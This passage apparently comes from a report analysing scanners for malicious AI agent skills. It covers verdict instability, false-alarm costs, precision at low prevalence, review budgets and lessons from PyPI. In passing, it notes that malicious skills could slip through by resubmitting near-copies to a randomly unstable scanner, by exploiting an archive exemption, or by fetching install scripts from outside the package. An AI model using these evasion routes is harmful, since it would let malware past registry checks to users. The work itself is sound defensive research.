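The malicious skills in this test also seem to have been synthetic, which matters because one of the new exemptions could help a common real attack. Under that exemption, the model should treat an archive it can't inspect as a reason for uncertainty rather than rejection. ClawHavoc's Windows malware came in such an archive. The revised prompt might still catch these skills from other evidence, but someone should test it on them before a registry adopts it.

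Sanko and Tian provide separate evidence that the question a model is asked can matter more than the model itself. When they gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked whether each of 400 lines reduced human oversight, it reached an F1 of 0.65. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector, using the same model with their own prompts, reached at most 0.36, and only when a line counted as flagged if either scanner flagged it. Most lines that reduce oversight are harmless conveniences, so the scanners had not been built to find them and their prompts covered other things.

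### Different verdicts on the same skill

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a scanner that uses one can pass a skill on one run and flag it on the next. Yang and colleagues ran the four model-based scanners three times with Qwen3.6. The table shows how many skills in the two wild datasets received different verdicts from run to run, and the average F1 and its standard deviation across the three runs.

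| Scanner | Verdicts changed, January collection | F1 | Verdicts changed, wild MalSkillBench | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 16.3% | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 2.4% | 0.974 ± 0.003 |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 10.2% | 0.967 ± 0.004 |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 42.2% | 0.617 ± 0.016 |
| A.I.G | 64.3% | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 31.9% | 0.891 ± 0.011 |

F1 usually varies little between runs because it depends only on totals. If one run misses an attack that the previous run caught, and catches another that the previous run missed, F1 doesn't change. A.I.G changed its verdict on nearly a third of the wild MalSkillBench skills, while its F1 varied by about 0.01. The standard deviation of F1 was above 0.02 in only five of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset, and the highest was 0.061, for A.I.G on the January collection.

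Simple probability shows how unstable A.I.G was there. If a scanner flags a skill with probability *p* on each run, the chance that three runs don't all agree is

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

This rate can't exceed 75%, which is what would result if each verdict were a coin toss. A rate of 64.3% is roughly what would result if every skill in the collection had a 70% chance of being flagged on each run. An attacker whose skill had those odds could submit three near-copies and have about a 66% chance that at least one passed.

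Turning down the model's randomness doesn't fully stop verdicts from changing between runs. According to Cisco's own documentation, as cited by Yang and colleagues, verdicts changed for 14% of skills over five runs at the least random setting. A registry could scan each skill several times and send it to a human reviewer if the verdicts differ. This would identify doubtful cases, but with skills like those in the January collection, reviewers would receive more than half of what A.I.G scanned.

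### Which errors look repairable

The easiest errors to fix are plain misreadings, such as keyword collisions and permission names that a rule fails to recognise. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures for each cause, these make up a little under a quarter of the findings behind false alarms. Developers already correct them one at a time. The release notes for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.5.3*, a later version than the one in the study, list a fix for a rule that flagged a common JavaScript text-search command as unsafe handling of output.

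Incomplete inspection currently causes both false alarms and missed attacks, but it should also be fairly easy to handle. Cisco's scanner flags some benign skills because it couldn't analyse enough of them. In more than half of the cases where its model-based mode missed a payload, the model had never received the skill's instructions. A registry could send incompletely inspected skills to review instead of treating the missing analysis as evidence that they are malicious or benign.

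False alarms about purpose look easier to fix than missed attacks. The revised prompt greatly reduced them where they were common, and other evidence can also help. The hybrid system of Truong-Le and colleagues raised far fewer false alarms than Cisco's scanner at the same recall, although they caution that the systems differ as a whole, so the design alone may not explain the gap. Better prompts caught some of the attacks missed earlier, but the results on SkillSafetyBench show that a scanner can still miss most attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

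Some errors will remain however well a model understands a skill's files. If a skill tells the user to install a program from another site, its files may look the same whether that program is a real tool or malware. To find out which it is, someone has to download the program and examine it, or run it in a sandbox.

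## What a false alarm costs compared with a missed attack

Better rules and prompts won't remove every error, so a registry has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more attack. The answer depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The same error rates in a registry of 100,000 skills

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed in January. That makes 160 malicious skills and 99,840 benign ones. The table applies the measured recall and FPR of three scanners to this registry. The last column gives the precision if 1% of the skills were malicious, the upper end of the planning range.

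| Scanner | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (recall 93.0%, FPR 6.3%) | 149 | 11 | 6,290 | 2.3% | 13% |
| SkillSieve, all layers (94.5%, 1.5%) | 151 | 9 | 1,498 | 9% | 39% |
| ClawHub's static rules (7.4%, 0% to 0.5%) | 12 | 148 | 0 to about 500 | 2% to 100% | 13% to 100% |

skill-vetter had the best F1 of the six scanners that Yang and colleagues tested, but about 98 of every 100 skills it flagged here would be harmless. ClawHub's rules raised no false alarms on 591 benign skills, which is still compatible with an FPR of about 0.5%. Their precision could therefore be perfect or as low as skill-vetter's, and they would miss most of the attacks either way.

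SkillSieve might do better on a real registry than the table suggests. Hou and Yang (2026) report that its first layer flagged about 32% of the benign skills in their benchmark but only 13.9% of all ClawHub skills, so the benchmark's benign skills seem unusually suspicious. If the later layers cleared the same share of false alarms on ClawHub as on the benchmark, the final false positive rate would be about 0.65% and the precision about 19%.

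For half of a scanner's flags to be correct, it has to raise exactly as many false alarms as true ones:

FPR = recall × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

With a recall of 93%, the required FPR is 0.93 × 160 / 99,840, or about 0.15%. skill-vetter's FPR is 42 times higher. At 1% prevalence, the required FPR is 0.94%, still lower than SkillSieve's. Confirming an FPR below 0.15% would take about 2,000 benign test skills with no false alarms, more than three times as many skills as Yang and colleagues used.

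### When a flag is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a skill is malicious, given everything the scanner reported. If the registry passes the skill, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it flags the skill, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. It should therefore flag the skill when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as flagging when *p* is above 1 / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as costly, the registry should flag any skill with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. If it is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%.

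In the example, skill-vetter raises 42 false alarms for each attack it catches, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 42 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio for SkillSieve is about 10.

A single decision rule can produce many more false alarms per attack caught than these averages suggest. In SkillSieve's final jury, two votes for "malicious" are enough to flag a skill, but two votes for "safe" aren't enough to clear it. The system holds the skill as malicious until a person reads it, because Hou and Yang consider misses worse than false alarms. On their benchmark, four skills ended with this kind of split and one of them was malicious, so the rule produced three false alarms to catch one attack. At the same rates, the system would hold about 900 benign skills in the 100,000-skill registry to catch three attacks, or 300 for each. Four skills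 are too few to estimate either rate well, but the ratio of false alarms to attacks caught would be about 100 times higher in the registry because attacks are much rarer there than in the benchmark.

### Blocking, warning and review need different thresholds

A registry can do more than flag or pass a skill, and the next table compares four possible responses. The costs are invented, except for the $5 review, which is a rough estimate based on the pace of Li and colleagues' manual review. At that pace, a case takes about 5.6 minutes (assuming a 160-hour month), which costs a little under $5 at $50 an hour. The table assumes that reviewers are always right and that a warning prevents half the harm.

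| Response | Cost if the skill is benign | Cost if it is malicious | Cheapest when the probability of malice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $0 | $1,000 | below 0.2% |
| Warn users | $1 | $500 | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Send to a reviewer | $5 | $5 | 0.8% to 95% |
| Block without review | $100 | $0 | above 95% |

A flag from skill-vetter (2.3% chance that the skill is malicious) or SkillSieve (9%) would justify a review but not an automatic block. Without reviewers, the registry would have to choose between warning and blocking, and blocking would do less expected harm when that chance is above about 17%. At 1% prevalence, of the two tools, only SkillSieve would pass that threshold. Because blocking requires stronger evidence than review, the block-grade false-positive rate that SkillGate's developers report is useful alongside the overall rate.

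The damage from a missed attack varies enormously. Two of the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and one stolen login key can lead to far more than $1,000 of damage. The damage also depends on how many people use the compromised code. *Incident Report* (2026), from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python code, describes an attack on the widely used package LiteLLM. People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI withdrew them.

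Reviewing a popular skill takes about as much work as reviewing an obscure one, but a missed attack in a popular skill affects more people, so a registry should review popular skills on weaker evidence. The case for blocking them automatically is less clear, because a wrongful block also affects more people.

A mistaken block does less harm if it can be reversed. PyPI's administrators used to have little choice but to delete a suspected project, which was practically irreversible. PyPI has since introduced a quarantine status, which stops people installing a project until an administrator decides what to do with it (*Project Quarantine*, 2024). Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one, after its owner removed disguised code that broke PyPI's rules. People had already reported these projects, so a scanner's flags would probably include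 many more mistakes. PyPI now also quarantines projects automatically when enough trusted reporters agree.

### What PyPI's administrators would tolerate

PyPI began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because of the number of false alarms. For *Bad Snakes* (2023), Vu and colleagues interviewed PyPI's administrators, who considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. The tools they tested had rates between 15% and 97%. Newman, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that a useful scanner would need a rate of around 0.01%, even if it missed some malware. With 20,000 releases a week, a rate of 0.01% would produce two false alarms a week, compared with 200 at 1%.

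The administrators' available time implies a looser limit. They had about 20 minutes a week and expected to spend about a minute on each alert, so they could have read about 20 alerts a week, which corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%. At SkillSieve's benchmark FPR of 1.5%, they would have received about 300.

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) later tested a detector on about 91,800 PyPI packages they had collected over 37 days. They counted 216 as malicious, or 0.24%, close to the rate in the example above. The last column shows the number of extra false alarms for each additional malicious package caught, compared with the row above.

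| FPR limit | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | – |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 8 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 523 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 1,527 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these settings is 1%. Montaruli and colleagues recommend 0.1% for PyPI because it fits the 20-minute budget, but at that setting the detector misses more than half of the malicious packages. At a minute per alert, the 1% setting would have required about two more hours of reading a week and caught 88 more malicious packages. The 20-minute budget therefore looks too small, at least if the detector's recall is as good as it appears.

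A company that checks only the packages it uses can be less strict. Montaruli and colleagues ran the detector at the 10% setting on 1,596 releases that one company depended on and got 46 false alarms in 37 days. None of those releases was malicious, so the trial doesn't show how many attacks the detector would have caught.

Security researchers have also accepted far more false alarms than PyPI's administrators would. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) tested a detector called Cerebro on new packages from PyPI and npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript. 81.5% of Cerebro's PyPI flags and 64.2% of its npm flags were false, but one of the researchers could check all the flags in about an hour a day, which the team found acceptable.

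PyPI benefits from this difference because outside researchers run their own scans and send it the results. PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI did this with one full-time safety employee and a handful of volunteers. Skill registries could also use outside researchers if someone is willing to read the false alarms.

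### Spending a fixed number of review hours

The decision rule assumes that a registry can always pay for more review. At the invented costs above, reading every skill would be worthwhile if a miss cost more than about $3,000, but it would take one person nearly five years. A registry with a fixed number of review hours should rank its flagged skills by their probability of being malicious and read from the top until the time runs out.

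The table shows how long the flags from the 0.16% example would take to read.

| Time per flag | skill-vetter's 6,439 flags | SkillSieve's 1,649 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, the PyPI estimate | 107 hours | 27 hours |
| 5.6 minutes, from Li and colleagues | 601 hours | 154 hours |
| 15 minutes | 1,610 hours | 412 hours |

If the registry has 100 hours for review and each flag takes 5.6 minutes, reviewers can read about 1,070 flags. Reading in random order, they would find about 25 malicious skills among skill-vetter's flags or 98 among SkillSieve's, even though the two scanners have almost the same recall.

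A scanner with lower recall could do better still. SkillScreen with GPT-5.5 as a second stage (recall 71.8%, FPR 0.6%) would raise 714 flags. Reviewers could read them all in 67 hours and find 115 malicious skills. With 1,000 hours, the ranking would reverse, because reviewers could finish the longer lists too. The rates come from different tests, so a registry shouldn't use them to choose between these particular scanners. It should, however, compare scanners at the number of flags its reviewers can read.

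### What scanning costs

Yang and colleagues estimated what each scan would cost at commercial prices for the language models. The next table multiplies their figures by 100,000.

| Scanner | With Qwen3.6 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | $40 | $3,072 |
| skill-vetter | $116 | $50,575 |
| SkillSpector | $316 | $16,220 |
| A.I.G | $466 | $55,304 |

The most expensive combination costs about 1,400 times as much as the cheapest, but spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy. skill-vetter had a higher F1 with Qwen3.6 than with GPT-5.4 and cost less than 1/400 as much. Hou and Yang estimate that SkillSieve costs $0.006 per skill, or $600 for 100,000, because it sends only about 14% of skills to a language model.

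With a cheap model, nearly all the money goes on reviewing flagged skills. Scanning 100,000 skills with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 costs $116, while 601 hours of review at $50 an hour costs about $30,000. The total is about $200 for each malicious skill found, compared with about $55 for SkillSieve.

A registry also has to rescan skills when they change. If every skill changed once a month, a year of scanning would cost between $480 and $664,000, depending on the scanner and model. The library *Scientific Agent Skills* averaged 9.7 releases a month. Its maintainers scan changed skills when someone proposes an update, and rescan the whole library at least every 30 days or whenever the scanner or its model changes.

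Model-based scanners can give different verdicts on the same skill from run to run. A registry should therefore record exactly which files a reviewer has cleared, so that a rescan doesn't send unchanged skills back for review.

### The burden on authors and maintainers

The August scan of *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 988 findings, although the scanner marked 147 of the 163 skills as safe. Reading the findings at 5.6 minutes each would take about 92 hours. An earlier scan in July covered 154 skills and produced 817 findings, 33 of them critical. The maintainers checked the critical findings and confirmed none of them.

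Most of the critical findings in August came from the rules that flag a skill's normal use of its own API key as theft, and eight of the 11 skills with critical findings openly name a credential in their metadata. Another rule, meant to find skills with complementary descriptions, flagged 301 pairs, mostly by matching common function words. It flagged none of the 20 pairs whose descriptions were most alike. A maintainer can't fix findings like these by improving a skill. The checks were still of some use, since one of the less severe findings was genuine and the maintainers fixed it.

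Workloft, a smaller operator that runs a fleet of agents, had a similar experience. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector's static rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files there. They read all 276 high or critical findings and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 were wrong. Workloft now blocks any installation with a high or critical finding. This rule would block 41 of the 107 harmless items, but it caught nine of ten malicious skills planted as a test. SkillSpector's own verdict would have passed four of the ten. Alfred and Bob treat a block as a request for human review, which is workable for 41 items, but at the same rate a registry of 100,000 skills would need about 38,000 reviews.

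False alarms also take up skill authors' time. According to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*, an author whose release is flagged as malicious should download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. OpenClaw can also hide a publisher's skills or make future releases start out hidden, and it lifts the restriction if it confirms a false positive. Authors can request a new scan or appeal, according to OpenClaw's *API and trust*. If each of the 6,290 wrongly flagged authors in the example spent an hour responding (assuming one skill each), they would lose about ten times as many hours as reviewers would need to read every flag.

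False alarms can also make skills harder to inspect. The developer iret77 disputed ClawHub's suspicious flag on the skill clawsy and blamed it on install scripts in earlier versions. To clear the flag, iret77 moved all the scripts out of the package. SKILL.md now contains an instruction to download an install script from GitHub and run it immediately. Even if the skill is harmless, ClawHub's scanners can no longer find that code in the package, and the new instruction resembles the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc.

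### Which costs and prevalence favour each view

Flagging widely makes most sense during an attack. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub in February, two-thirds of skill-vetter's flags would be correct. At ordinary rates, flagging widely is worthwhile only if automatic checks can clear the false alarms with little effort, or if a missed attack is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

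Limiting alarms makes sense for a registry with rare attacks and a small, fixed review team. But the PyPI figures show that it can be a mistake if a few more hours of reading would catch many more attacks.

Blocking a skill only after it misbehaves in a sandbox makes sense when a wrongful block is much worse than using extra computing time. SkillSentry could test the 6,439 skills that skill-vetter flagged in about nine days on one machine. If its error rates on SkillTrustBench held for those skills, it would still flag 143 of the 149 attacks among them, along with 264 harmless skills, raising precision from 2.3% to 35%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because harmless skills that one scanner wrongly flags may be more likely to trigger false alarms in another.

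Checking the surrounding project is cheaper still, at about $62 for the same flags. If the check cleared 99.5% of the false alarms, as it did with the flagged cases that Holzbauer and colleagues examined, it would save about 580 hours of review, worth $29,000. But it would also clear some attacks, and nobody has measured how many. If a missed attack costs $1,000, the check would save money overall only if it cleared fewer than about 29 of the 149 attacks. If a missed attack costs $10,000, it would have to clear fewer than three.

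Publishing several signals lets people decide for themselves how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. A company whose agents can access customer data can reject a skill on weak evidence that a hobbyist might reasonably ignore. But publishing signals also makes every user repeat work that one reviewer could do for all of them. If the 6,290 wrongly flagged skills each had 360 downloads, the average for the less popular half of ClawHub, and each download meant a minute spent reading warnings, users would spend about 37,700 hours on false alarms that the registry's reviewers could have cleared in about 600 hours.
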